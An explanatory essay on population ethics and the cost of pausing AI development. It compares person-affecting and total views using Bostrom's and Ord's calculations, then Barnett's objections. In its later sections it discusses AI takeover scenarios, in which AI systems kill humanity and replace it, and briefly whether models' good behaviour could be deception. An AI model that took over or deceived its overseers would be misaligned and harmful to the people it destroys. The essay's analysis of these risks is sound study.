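# Does delaying AI's benefits cost anything? Person-affecting and impersonal answers

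## What does it mean for a benefit to be delayed, and for whom?

How bad it would be to delay AI's benefits is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will live and how many people there will be. Companies that develop advanced AI expect it to cure major diseases and perhaps to lengthen human lives a great deal. Many critics, worried about the dangers, want governments to slow or pause that development. If the companies are right about the cures, a pause would delay them, and some people would die who could have been saved. How bad that is depends heavily on whether a gain to someone who lives later can make up for a loss to someone alive now.

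We will use one example throughout. Suppose that AI systems design a therapy that stops ageing and repairs the damage it has already done. People who take it can still die in accidents or epidemics, but they no longer grow frail. The therapy arrives in 2035 if development continues without interruption, or in 2045 if governments impose a ten-year pause. For now, assume that the two futures are otherwise the same, so the pause makes AI neither safer nor more dangerous.

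Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development delays a therapy for heart failure from 2035 to 2045. For humanity, the therapy is a *postponed benefit*, one that it receives later than it could have. For a woman who would die of heart failure in 2040 without it, the therapy is a *forfeited benefit*, one that a particular person never receives because it comes after that person's death. Both descriptions fit the same delay, and it is easy to reason from one and forget the other. Someone who says "we would get there in the end," for example, is leaving out the people who die before the therapy arrives.

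In *Should We Value Population?*, the Oxford philosopher John Broome (2005) defines the benefit of continuing to live as the difference between how good a person's life will be overall if she lives on and how good it will be overall if she dies now. He leaves open what makes a life good, whether accomplishments or simply the total of good things in it. On any such measure, what she loses by dying depends on the life she would otherwise have had. Escaping heart failure at 80 might bring her a few more years, many of them poor ones, without the therapy, but it might bring her centuries with it. The prospect of the therapy therefore makes an ordinary death in 2040 a much greater loss than a medically identical death in 1940.

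### Two ways to score the same pause

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person living it. An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, not of what anyone is obliged to do. Someone could judge the 2035 outcome better than the 2045 outcome and still deny that anyone has a duty to hurry. Broome calls the connection between goodness and obligation contentious and discusses only goodness. The comparison of views here does the same.

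On an *impersonal view*, the value of an outcome does not depend on which particular people exist in it. The best-known example is the *total view*, on which an outcome is better when the total welfare of everyone who ever lives is greater. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined one universe with a million happy beings and another with two million, all equally happy. He preferred the second, which is also the better one on the total view.

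On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* gives "We ought to increase happiness" as an example of an impersonal principle, and "It is better to do what affects people for the better" as an example of a person-affecting one. The difference between them becomes clear when a choice changes who exists.

The philosopher Jan Narveson supplied the classic argument for treating them differently in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He asked whose happiness increases when a couple has a happy child, leaving aside the child's effects on other people. He argued that it cannot be the child's, because the child had no earlier, less happy state to compare with. He imagined a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, and then explains that the country will soon take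 in a city of very happy Martians. The average goes up, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thought that preferring the larger of Smart's two universes was a matter of taste. Much later, he said the paper's main point was that utilitarianism commits people only to making people happy, not to making happy people.

Broome turned Narveson's idea about duties into a claim about goodness, which he named the "intuition of neutrality", and showed how much everyday practice relies on it. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have children and later descendants, whose total welfare will generally far exceed their own. But Broome knew of no economist who had included these descendants when valuing road safety. He argued that overcrowding does not explain the omission, because people who already exist use up resources too, and hardly anyone thinks that is a reason to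 let them die.

Broome shares the intuition but concludes that we must reject it, at least as a claim about goodness. In one of his arguments, he supposes that adding a person with a modest life is exactly as good as not adding her, and that the same is true of adding her with a much better life. The two lives must then be equally good additions, which is plainly false, because the second is better for her and worse for nobody. A defender of neutrality therefore needs another account of what "neutral" means. The total view also has awkward consequences, and philosophers have not settled on a theory that avoids all such problems.

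Three people illustrate how the two kinds of view differ on the pause. Ruth is the woman who will die in 2040 unless she gets the therapy first. Daniel is younger and will still be alive in 2045. Ida will be born in 2050, but only if Ruth has died, because the example assumes that the world has room for a fixed number of people. The figures are arbitrary and count welfare from 2035 onwards. A year of life is worth 0.8 before treatment and 1 after it, and everyone who has the therapy lives until 2535. The last column uses a *narrow* person-affecting view, which does not count being brought into existence as a benefit.

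| Person | Welfare if therapy comes in 2035 | Welfare if therapy comes in 2045 | Effect of the pause, total view | Effect of the pause, narrow person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, dies during the delay | 500 | 4 | −496 | −496 |
| Daniel, survives the delay | 500 | 498 | −2 | −2 |
| Ida, born after the delay | never exists | 485 | +485 | not counted |
| All three | 1,000 | 987 | −13 | −498 |

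Ruth's loss is the same size in both columns. People who hold the total view count it in full, then subtract Ida's 485 years. That leaves a loss of 13 years, made up of the ten in which nobody occupied Ruth's place and a little for the years that she and Daniel spent untreated. On the total view, then, the loss from this pause is roughly what its length would suggest. On the narrow person-affecting view, the loss is the rest of Ruth's life, because Ida's good fortune doesn't benefit Ruth, and without the pause Ida would never have existed to miss out.

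Either of two changes to the example would make the two views' totals agree. First, suppose that being brought into existence counts as a benefit to Ida. Her 485 then goes into the last column as well. Parfit made the general point that a person-affecting principle is an alternative to the total view only if we assume that conceiving someone cannot benefit that person. Second, suppose instead that the world has room for everybody, and that Ida would be born in 2050 with or without the pause. Her row drops to zero on both views, and each gives −498. The views still differ in what they compare this loss with. On the total view, it is a loss out of all the welfare there will ever be, including that of every later generation, and it may be a very small fraction of that if the future is long.

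The example also treats Ida as one definite person whose birth depends on the pause in a simple way. In reality, a ten-year pause would change who meets whom and when they have children, so over time nearly everyone born would be a different person from those who would have been born without the pause. This complication is known as the non-identity problem.

### The premise about AI and long life

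Delay matters little unless advanced AI would extend and improve lives on a large scale. Both sides of the argument can assume that it would. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) supposes that superintelligent AI could find cures for all diseases and develop rejuvenation therapies that restore sick and old people to youthful vigour.

Some developers expect much of this soon. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Shrivastav reported in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. He said this to prospective investors in a video for the company's stock market flotation, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).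 He had already argued in a 2024 essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). In the same essay he suggested that life expectancy could double to 150, because it had already nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. That precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the twentieth-century gain came from preventing deaths in childhood and from infection, which is different from slowing ageing itself.

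The best-informed doubts about AI's benefits concern how soon they will arrive. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a cancer drug keeps patients in remission for five years, and that no amount of intelligence shortens the wait. The problem is acute in longevity research, where the result that matters is how long the subjects live. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan. Amodei has guessed that trials might shrink to about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier.

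Even by a developer's own figures, 2035 looks early. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) reports that clinical trials take nearly seven and a half years on average and that the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15. At that pace, a drug whose research began at the end of 2026 would be approved between 2038 and 2041, and would then have to be manufactured and made available to patients. Bostrom, who accepts the premise about superintelligence, concedes that medical advances from weaker systems would have to pass through trials and would then need more time to reach people worldwide.

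Even if cures would be slow to arrive anyway, a pause can still do substantial harm by delaying them further. If trials and manufacture add 15 years with or without a pause, a therapy might arrive in 2050 without one and in 2060 with one. The delay from the pause is still ten years, but the slow rollout changes who misses the therapy because of it. They are now the people who die in the 2050s.

The doubts also suggest that a pause might delay a therapy by less than the length of the pause. Some of the slow work need not wait for more advanced AI. Laboratories could keep collecting data during a pause, and Transformer notes that existing models already help researchers design drugs. If that work is the real bottleneck, ten years without new AI might delay the medicine by only three or four years. Therapies also reach different countries at different times. Someone who dies in 2050, in a country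 that would not have had the therapy until 2060 even without a pause, loses nothing because of the pause. The 2035/2045 case leaves all this out, so it makes pausing look more harmful than it might prove to be.

### What a delay costs, and whether it is worth it

The case also leaves out why people propose a pause, which is usually to gain time to make AI safer. Arguments about AI policy often conflate two questions. The first is how much is lost through the delay itself, with everything else held fixed. The second is whether the added safety is worth that loss.

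Bostrom's comparison with surgery helps separate the two questions. A patient with severe heart disease can have a dangerous operation now or wait in the hope that the surgeon becomes more skilful. Each month of waiting carries some risk of a fatal heart attack, and that risk is the same whether or not the surgeon is improving. To decide, the patient needs to know both that risk and how fast the surgeon is improving. Someone who answers Ruth's complaint by pointing out that human extinction would be far worse than a ten-year wait has moved from the first question to the second. That answer may well justify the pause, but it does not make her loss any smaller.

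People's views on how much harm delay does need not determine whether they support it. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. In a passage that Transformer quotes, she grants that delay could harm her seriously, including by costing her her fertility, but says she would still wait longer for a cure if it meant approaching the new technology more carefully. Somebody else might think delay itself does little harm but oppose a pause because they expect it to backfire. Bostrom lists several ways it could. For example, the work could move to less scrupulous developers, or a pause could come too early and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help.

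The choice of view affects both answers. In 2003 Bostrom argued from the impersonal view that even very long delays could be worth accepting if they lowered the risk of an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His 2026 paper openly counts only people who already exist, and for many of the assumptions he tries, it favours launching superintelligence soon, at levels of risk that would horrify most readers and did horrify the mathematician Haggstrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objected that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about, and that Bostrom had chosen to publish this half of the analysis first. Bostrom's two papers can both be right, since they add up the gains and losses of different sets of people.

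## How much does a delay cost if only total welfare counts?

In the example of Ruth, Daniel and Ida, the ten-year pause meant only 13 fewer years of good life on the total view, but that example kept the population fixed. Advanced technology might let humanity settle other stars, in which case a pause would also delay the start of a far larger population.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives such a delay prevents. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, so a civilisation that reaches a star a century late loses a century of its output and the lives that output could have supported. Bostrom originally planned to cover the impersonal side in his 2026 paper on superintelligence as well, but he set that part aside and warned that he might never complete it. The 2003 figures are therefore still the place to start.

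### Counting the lives

Milan Cirkovic had earlier used the rate at which entropy increases to estimate that each century of delay loses $10^{46}$ or more potential lives in our part of the universe. Bostrom wanted a lower bound and thought this a poor one, because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost entropy to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

He counted stars instead. The Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly $10^{13}$ of them. With advanced nanotechnology, the energy of one star might run a planet-sized computer at $10^{42}$ operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$ operations per second, or fewer, and simulating a convincing environment for it adds little. Dividing the total computing power by the needs of one brain gives the number of minds that could run at once:

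$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If a life lasts about a century, then $10^{38}$ minds running for a century amount to $10^{38}$ lives, so each century of delay loses that many. A century has about $3 \times 10^{9}$ seconds, so the loss per second is about $3 \times 10^{28}$ lives, which Bostrom rounds to $10^{29}$.

Those figures depend on a technology that nobody has built, and on the claim that a simulated brain is a person whose life can go well or badly. For readers who doubt that claim, Bostrom also gives an estimate based on biological humans. If each star supports $10^{10}$ of them, somewhat more than live on Earth today, the supercluster holds $10^{23}$ people at a time. Each second of delay then loses over $10^{13}$ (ten trillion) potential lives, more than a thousand for every person now alive.

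The first population is a thousand trillion times as large as the second, so these numbers are very uncertain. This doesn't much concern Bostrom, because his argument needs only that the loss be huge. His estimates also cover only the supercluster, which is a small part of what humanity might eventually reach, but the larger the region, the more uncertain it is whether another civilisation will have settled it first.

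Bostrom treats the lives that a delay prevents as lost value because he assumes they would have been worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because people commonly suppose that even present-day lives are usually worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide at least tolerable conditions. The second reason is less convincing than the first, since a civilisation might be able to give its members good lives but not do so, particularly if most of them were simulated minds that it kept for their work. If the average life in that future were worse than no life at all, people who hold the total view should welcome the delay.

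He also assumes that value adds up across people, so that one person's happiness counts for no less because trillions of others are happy too. And he gives a good life the same weight whenever it occurs, which many economists would dispute. Given these assumptions, almost any theory of welfare leads to the same conclusion, including one that values friendship, noble character or beauty and not just pleasure. Bostrom thinks the assumptions can be relaxed a little. If part of a population's value comes from its diversity, extra people may add less and less of that part, but the loss is still enormous as long as some other significant part keeps growing with the number of people.

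### The same loss as a share

The loss is small compared with everything that remains, because galaxies last for billions of years. If we assume for simplicity that the supercluster's resources last one billion years and run down at a steady rate, a year's delay wastes one billionth of them, and a ten-year pause wastes one part in 100 million.

On Bostrom's computational figures, the supercluster could support $10^{45}$ lives over that billion years, and the ten-year pause prevents $10^{37}$ of them. On his biological figures, the total is $10^{30}$ and the loss is $10^{22}$. Both give the same share, one life in 100 million. If Bostrom overestimated the number of stars or underestimated the computation needed to simulate a brain, correcting the error would change the loss and the total by the same factor, leaving the share unchanged. The share is therefore much more reliable than the count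 of lives. It depends mainly on how long the resources last and how evenly they run down.

The supply may well last longer than a billion years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) notes that the smallest stars burn for trillions of years and that new stars will keep forming for at least a trillion. If the supply lasted a trillion years, a year's delay would waste a trillionth of it.

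Counting wasted starlight may also overstate the loss from a delay. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lives, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that could exploit this would want the stars mainly as fuel, and almost all the fuel would still be there after a ten-year pause. Ord also describes a strategy in which a civilisation gathers its resources and waits more than a trillion years before using most of them, because computers need less energy to erase information in a colder universe. A ten-year pause would hardly matter to such a plan. The plan is speculative, though. Other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help, and Ord warns that there may be no hardware that works reliably at those temperatures.

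### Galaxies moving out of reach

Some losses from delay occur however people use the stars. The expansion of space is accelerating, so some galaxies are already too distant for a light signal sent today ever to reach them. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, and about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it. Each year the limit moves inwards by about one light year, putting about three more galaxies permanently out of humanity's reach.

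This loss is about one part in five billion of the whole each year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the proportional loss of volume is about three times the proportional loss of radius, or three parts in 16.5 billion. More recent data barely change the result. *Cosmological horizons* (Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, 2025) uses measurements that the Planck Collaboration published in 2020, and its figures put the limit at 16.59 billion light years.

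A ten-year pause would therefore put about 30 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. These would have been among the last that anyone reached. By Ord's calculation, travellers moving at the speed of light would get to 99% of the reachable galaxies within 100 billion years, and those at the very edge would take longer. Only an extremely long delay would lose a noticeable share, with about 0.02% lost after a million years, 2% after 100 million and 20% after a billion.

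In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) concedes that the loss of whole galaxies might seem to call for a "grand strategy of haste". He rejects the idea because he thinks the proportion lost is what matters. The speed of the spacecraft makes far more difference than the departure date. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships travelling at nearly the speed of light, so it would be worth spending a year to make them even very slightly faster.

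Whether a delay loses more through wasted starlight or receding galaxies depends on how long the stars last. If resources run down over a billion years, the wasted starlight matters about five times as much as the receding galaxies. If they last a trillion years, the receding galaxies matter about 200 times as much as the starlight. Because the receding galaxies alone account for one part in five billion each year, that is roughly the minimum yearly loss, at least for a civilisation that would eventually spread as far as physics allows.

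All of this assumes the expansion keeps accelerating, and cosmologists are less sure of that than they were. The usual model treats dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, as constant. But *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) reports that data from DESI, a survey covering millions of galaxies, favour dark energy that has recently weakened. In one model, the paper finds a 93.8% probability of the kind of dark energy that would eventually make the universe stop expanding and contract. That figure depends on the model's starting assumptions, and future measurements are needed, it says, to settle whether the weakening is real. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a final collapse a "remote possibility".

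Ord finds that if the universe kept expanding but its expansion permanently stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies humanity could reach, and humanity would lose less by starting late. If the universe collapsed instead, history would end at a fixed date, and a civilisation that started ten years late would have ten years less.

### Does the end of history move too?

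The example of Ruth, Daniel and Ida also had a closing date, since everyone who received the therapy lived until 2535, with or without the pause. Suppose instead that the pause postpones that date by ten years, to 2545. Daniel's welfare rises to 508 and Ida's to 495, while Ruth still gets only 4. Their total is now 1,007, seven more than without the pause. Ruth's loss is just as large, but on the total view the pause is now a slight improvement.

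Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, works this out for history as a whole. Let $v(t)$ be the value that humanity achieves per year at time $t$. On the total view, this is the welfare of everybody alive at that time. If history ends at time $\tau$, the total value of the future is the area under the curve from now until then:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt$$

Ord mostly discusses advances, which shift the whole curve to the left, but he notes that delays work the same way in reverse. A delay of $d$ years keeps humanity at its present level, $v_0$, for $d$ years and postpones everything after that by the same amount. The effect on total welfare depends on what happens at the end of the curve.

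If the end date is fixed, the delay pushes the last $d$ years of history past the end, and they never happen. Humanity gains $d$ years at the present level and loses $d$ years at the final level, $v_\tau$:

$$\text{change in } V \approx -(v_\tau - v_0)\,d$$

If the end date moves back by the same $d$ years, all of the original history still happens, and humanity gets some extra years at the present level:

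$$\text{change in } V \approx +v_0\,d$$

Let one unit be the current annual welfare of everyone on Earth combined. Suppose humanity stays at this level for another 100 years and then becomes a mature civilisation worth 1,000 units a year. Without a pause, history ends one billion years from now.

| Case | Years at 1 unit | Years at 1,000 units | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 100 | 999,999,900 | none |
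| Ten-year pause, end date fixed | 110 | 999,999,890 | −9,990 |
| Ten-year pause, end date moves back ten years | 110 | 999,999,900 | +10 |

With a fixed end date, the pause replaces ten mature years with ten ordinary ones, which reduces total welfare by 9,990 units. The whole future is worth about a trillion units, so this is again about one part in 100 million. Neither of Ord's formulas depends on how long the future is, so if history lasted only a million years, the loss in units would be the same but would be a larger share of the total.

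If the end date moves back with the delay, nothing is lost and the pause adds ten ordinary years. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord's non-mathematical essay on the idea, compares speeding up progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear one fewer song. Delay is like playing an extra song near the beginning.

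Which case is closer to the truth depends on what ends human history. The date is fixed if the cause is the Sun burning out, an asteroid or a supervolcano, but it moves if humanity brings about its own end at a certain stage of development, for example by inventing a weapon it cannot survive or by using up its resources. Ord takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely. He complains that economists usually hide the question by modelling progress as endless, so that there is always more future to bring forward, which he compares to a Ponzi scheme.

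Bostrom's estimate belongs with the cases where the end date is fixed, since the stars will burn out whether or not humanity delays. Ord classifies it slightly differently, as a case where delay changes how soon humanity reaches its full size but not its slow decline as the stars go out. This matters because the last years of history might be rather poor. If the timing of the decline doesn't change, a ten-year pause removes ten years at or near the peak, which are worth much more than the final years.

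Ord leaves open which kind of ending to expect, but someone who is unsure can still work out whether a pause lowers expected total welfare. If the end date is fixed with probability $p$, then on the table's figures it does so whenever $9{,}990p$ is greater than $10(1-p)$, which means whenever $p$ exceeds one in a thousand. The larger the mature civilisation, the lower this threshold. On Bostrom's biological figures, a settled supercluster would hold about ten trillion times as many people as Earth does now, so even a very slight chance of a fixed end date would be enough. The argument fails if history is likely to end before civilisation has grown much, because the final years would then be worth about the same as the present ones, and replacing ten of them with ten more like today would lose very little.

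The model also shifts every kind of progress by the same amount, whereas a pause in AI would hold back only one. Rocketry, energy technology and chip-making could continue during the pause, and AI research might then advance faster than it otherwise would have. If so, a ten-year pause might delay the mature civilisation by only five years, which would halve the fixed-date loss in the table. But Ord points out that an advance might let humanity skip some risk, which means that a delay could add to it. A nuclear war could end history early during the ten extra years at the present stage, and even a small chance of that would outweigh the ten units gained when the end date moves.

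### A pause that buys nothing

On the total view, changes in the chance of reaching a mature future at all matter so much that Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed. His conclusion doesn't imply that delay is harmless. Ord's preference for proportions makes sense when a delay brings something in return, because a small improvement in the prospects of the whole future can make up for the small share lost. If the delay brings nothing in return, a person who holds the total view has no reason to accept the loss, however small the share.

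Such a person may object even more strongly to a useless pause than somebody who cares only about people now alive. If a ten-year pause took a thousand years of life at the present quality from each of today's eight billion people, the loss would be eight trillion years of life, or 1,000 of the units in the table. That assumption is much too pessimistic, yet the fixed-date loss on the total view is almost ten times as large, even if a mature civilisation is worth only a thousand times as much per year as the present one. On Bostrom's biological figures, the same pause would prevent more than a trillion lives for each person alive today.

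The comparison went the other way for Ruth, Daniel and Ida, whose world had no room to grow. It might also do so if, without a pause, some people now alive would live long enough to enjoy a large part of those distant resources themselves. If the pause postpones the end date by the same length of time, it may not be a loss at all on the total view. But if the end date is fixed and civilisation would have grown a thousandfold, a ten-year pause that makes nobody safer loses as much welfare as the whole present world enjoys in 9,990 years.

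## Why does the total view put safety before speed?

The ten-year pause in that calculation did not reduce the risk of catastrophe. But on the total view, even a very long pause is worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

### Where the ten million years come from

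Bostrom doesn't derive the figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose again that the future holds a billion years of civilisation at a steady level, and that an existential catastrophe would wipe out all of it. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point then saves, on average, one hundredth of the whole:

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ years} = 10{,}000{,}000 \text{ years}$$

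A delay of ten million years loses the same amount, so at that point the gain and the loss cancel out.

Ten million is the minimum on these assumptions, because a delay costs nothing if civilisation would have perished anyway. Let $s$ be the chance of survival without the delay, $d$ the length of the delay and $T$ the billion years. The two options are equally good when

$$(s + 0.01)\left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right) = s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{0.01}{s + 0.01}\,T$$

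If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving without the delay, the longest delay worth accepting is 10 million years. At 49% it is 20 million years, and at 9% it is 100 million. Pessimists about survival should therefore accept a longer delay for the same improvement in the chance of survival.

Ord's figures for receding galaxies give a similar result. Waiting about 50 million years would lose us 1% of the reachable universe, so by that measure, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 50 million years. Ord thinks a one-year delay is worthwhile if it improves our chance of surviving to the launch date by one part in five billion.

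A ten-year pause wastes only one part in 100 million of the future, so lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.999999% would be enough to justify it. This is why Bostrom thinks utilitarians can replace the instruction to maximise expected total welfare with a simpler maxim, "Minimize existential risk!" The maxim is a shortcut that works only because realistic delays are so short. A utilitarian should usually refuse a delay of half a billion years if it would lower the risk by only one percentage point.

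The calculation assumes that the catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, that the delay lowers the risk, and that a civilisation saved now would go on to have a long future. Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, doubts all three assumptions in the case of AI. Barnett (2026) gives his reasons in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a January post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people find Bostrom's argument persuasive. He is arguing against longtermists, who hold that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future.

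### What would an AI takeover destroy?

A large enough asteroid would kill everybody and leave nobody to settle the stars. Barnett points out that AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, and could build a civilisation that might eventually spread across the universe. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he doesn't think it would be on the scale of Bostrom's lost galaxies.

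Barnett had approached the same question two years earlier in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where he considered what three moral views imply about AI systems that do not share human preferences. He found that delaying AI substantially to make it share those preferences was clearly good on only one of the three views, which was not the total view.

Barnett describes Bostrom's argument as being about the end of all intelligent life, but Bostrom also counts a drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe. A galaxy full of machines would therefore qualify if they had no welfare, but probably not if they were thriving. So the definition doesn't settle the dispute, which on the total view depends on how much welfare the AI civilisation would contain compared with the one humans would otherwise have built.

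If AI systems took over, the future might contain no welfare, because the systems would have no experiences. Barnett quotes Bostrom's phrase for such a future, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason why biological brains should produce moral value and equally sophisticated computers should not. Anyone who relies on the worry has to show that the systems likely to take over would lack welfare, not just that today's systems may lack it. If they also use the larger of Bostrom's estimates, which counts only simulated people, they can't claim that no computer could have a life worth living. They could still argue that a copy of a human brain has experiences and an AI system built differently does not.

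Dylan Richardson, commenting on Barnett's 2026 post, suggested that AI minds might be much stranger than the objection assumes. They might have only brief episodes of experience, or bursts of agony, and they might never build a civilisation. If suffering predominated, a takeover would lose more than 100% of the future's value, because the result would be worse than an empty universe.

AI systems might also have experiences but produce little welfare because they were pursuing something else. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, doubted that a single misaligned system that wiped out humanity would use resources as efficiently as he would to create things he valued. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that the kinds of beings a civilisation creates may matter much more than their number. The commenter expected people who reflect carefully on their preferences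 to end up wanting similar things, and noted that very rich people already give much of their wealth to causes they describe as altruistic.

On the total view, this reply depends on comparing the civilisation humans would realistically build with the one AI systems would build. Showing that an AI civilisation would fall short of the best possible future is not enough, because a human one probably would too. If humans would achieve a tenth of what the resources allow and AI systems a twentieth, a takeover loses half the value at stake. If those figures were swapped, the takeover would be an improvement. The evidence about human generosity bears only on the human side of this comparison, and evidence about what goals future AI systems will have is much harder to get.

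Some people answer Barnett by saying that an impartial person can still care which values shape the future. Even on the total view, someone who gives every nation's welfare equal weight will prefer a future without slavery to one run by slaveholders, if people in the first would live better. Similarly, someone could count an AI system's happiness exactly as much as a human's and still want to keep power away from systems that don't care about anyone's happiness. Ord's figures suggest how much this could matter, since he estimates that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

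But a person who gives this answer has to show that the values in question lead to more welfare. They could say instead that human art, traditions or self-government matter even where they make nobody better off. Many people would agree, but anyone who argues this way is no longer relying on the total view.

Not every catastrophe caused by AI would leave a successor. Toby Tremlett pointed out in the comments that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could look after themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too, so the loss would be as complete as in the asteroid case. If one AI catastrophe in ten were like this, and the other nine led to civilisations just as good as ours, the average loss would be 10%.

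The table shows how the verdict depends on that average. It again assumes a billion years of steady value, and also that humanity would probably keep control without a pause.

| Share of future value lost in a takeover | Longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point | Smallest cut in risk that justifies a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 10 million years | 1 in 100 million |
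| 10% | about 1 million years | 1 in 10 million |
| 0% | almost none | no realistic cut is enough |

On the total view, it makes no practical difference whether a takeover would lose 100% or 10% of future value, since nobody is proposing a pause of a million years. Barnett gives the example of delaying AI by a decade to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which he thinks is no longer worthwhile. On the total view, that delay is well worthwhile even if a takeover would lose only 10% of future value, and it stops being worthwhile only if the loss falls below about one part in a million.

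At 0% the verdict reverses, because the only loss from a takeover is then the harm to the people it kills. In the earlier example, one unit was a year of welfare for everyone now alive, and each year of delay meant losing 999 units. If the people killed would each have had 40 more years, a takeover would mean losing 40 units, so reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 0.4 units. That would justify a delay of about three and a half hours. Preventing a takeover that was otherwise certain would justify about two weeks.

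Barnett says that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He reaches this judgement by weighing the dangers and benefits of AI for people alive now. The judgement would make little sense for someone who held the total view and thought AI systems were perfect substitutes for us, and who would therefore be in a much greater hurry than Barnett is.

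The forum user Denkenberger thinks a loss of exactly 0% is extremely unlikely. In a comment on Barnett's post, he argued that the human and AI futures would have to differ in value by less than one part in a billion for a takeover to have no enormous long-term implications. He is right about the size of the stakes, but this doesn't settle which future is better. If an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as ours, the two futures will differ greatly, but the average loss is zero. Denkenberger added that the vast majority of people expect AI control to be worse. Vasco Grilo replied by asking whether most other primates would have said the same about humans taking over.

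People who want to apply Bostrom's calculation to AI therefore need a reason to think a takeover would make the future worse on average. Even a weak reason would be enough, because an expected loss of 1% is ten thousand times larger than the one part in a million that justifies Barnett's decade of delay. If they expected AI systems to do better than humans, the same calculation would imply that they should welcome a takeover, which most people would see as a reason to doubt the total view.

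### Does waiting make AI safer?

Barnett thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly and that delaying it would not meaningfully lower the risk. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version, and that a pause would mostly interrupt this process. He believes AI is following the same pattern, since language models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines. In his January 2026 post, he saw no evidence that this good behaviour was an elaborate deception.

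The comparison with aircraft is strongest for failures that people can survive and study. When an early aeroplane crashed, other people could examine the wreckage and improve the design. After a successful AI takeover, nobody would be in a position to do that. Wide use is therefore a good way to make limited AI systems safer, but it is much less reassuring about the first systems capable of taking over. Learning from use also takes time. The forum user titotal agreed with Barnett that society adapts to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. This supports slower progress, though not necessarily a complete halt.

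On the total view, Barnett's claim that a pause would "not meaningfully" lower the risk is also too weak. Most people would call a one-in-a-million reduction in risk negligible, but if a takeover would destroy everything, that is a hundred times the reduction needed to justify a ten-year pause. To defeat the argument, Barnett would have to show that the pause has practically no effect on risk or increases it.

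A pause might well increase existential risk. On the total view, an increase of one in a million would make the pause a serious mistake, just as a decrease of one in a million would make it well worth the delay. Nobody can measure effects this small, but people can judge whether a particular pause is more likely to help or to harm, and by roughly how much. On the total view, almost everything depends on that judgement. The length of the pause hardly matters, so a person who follows Bostrom's maxim should oppose a six-month pause that makes AI more dangerous and support a fifty-year one that makes it safer.

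### Can anyone know that the effect will last?

Barnett also objects that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Housing experts disagree about what a policy will do in 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data. Almost nobody would start a disastrous war because of a calculation that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. He thinks longtermists should have to meet the same standard for AI by showing that a delay would have permanent and predictable effects that don't "wash out".

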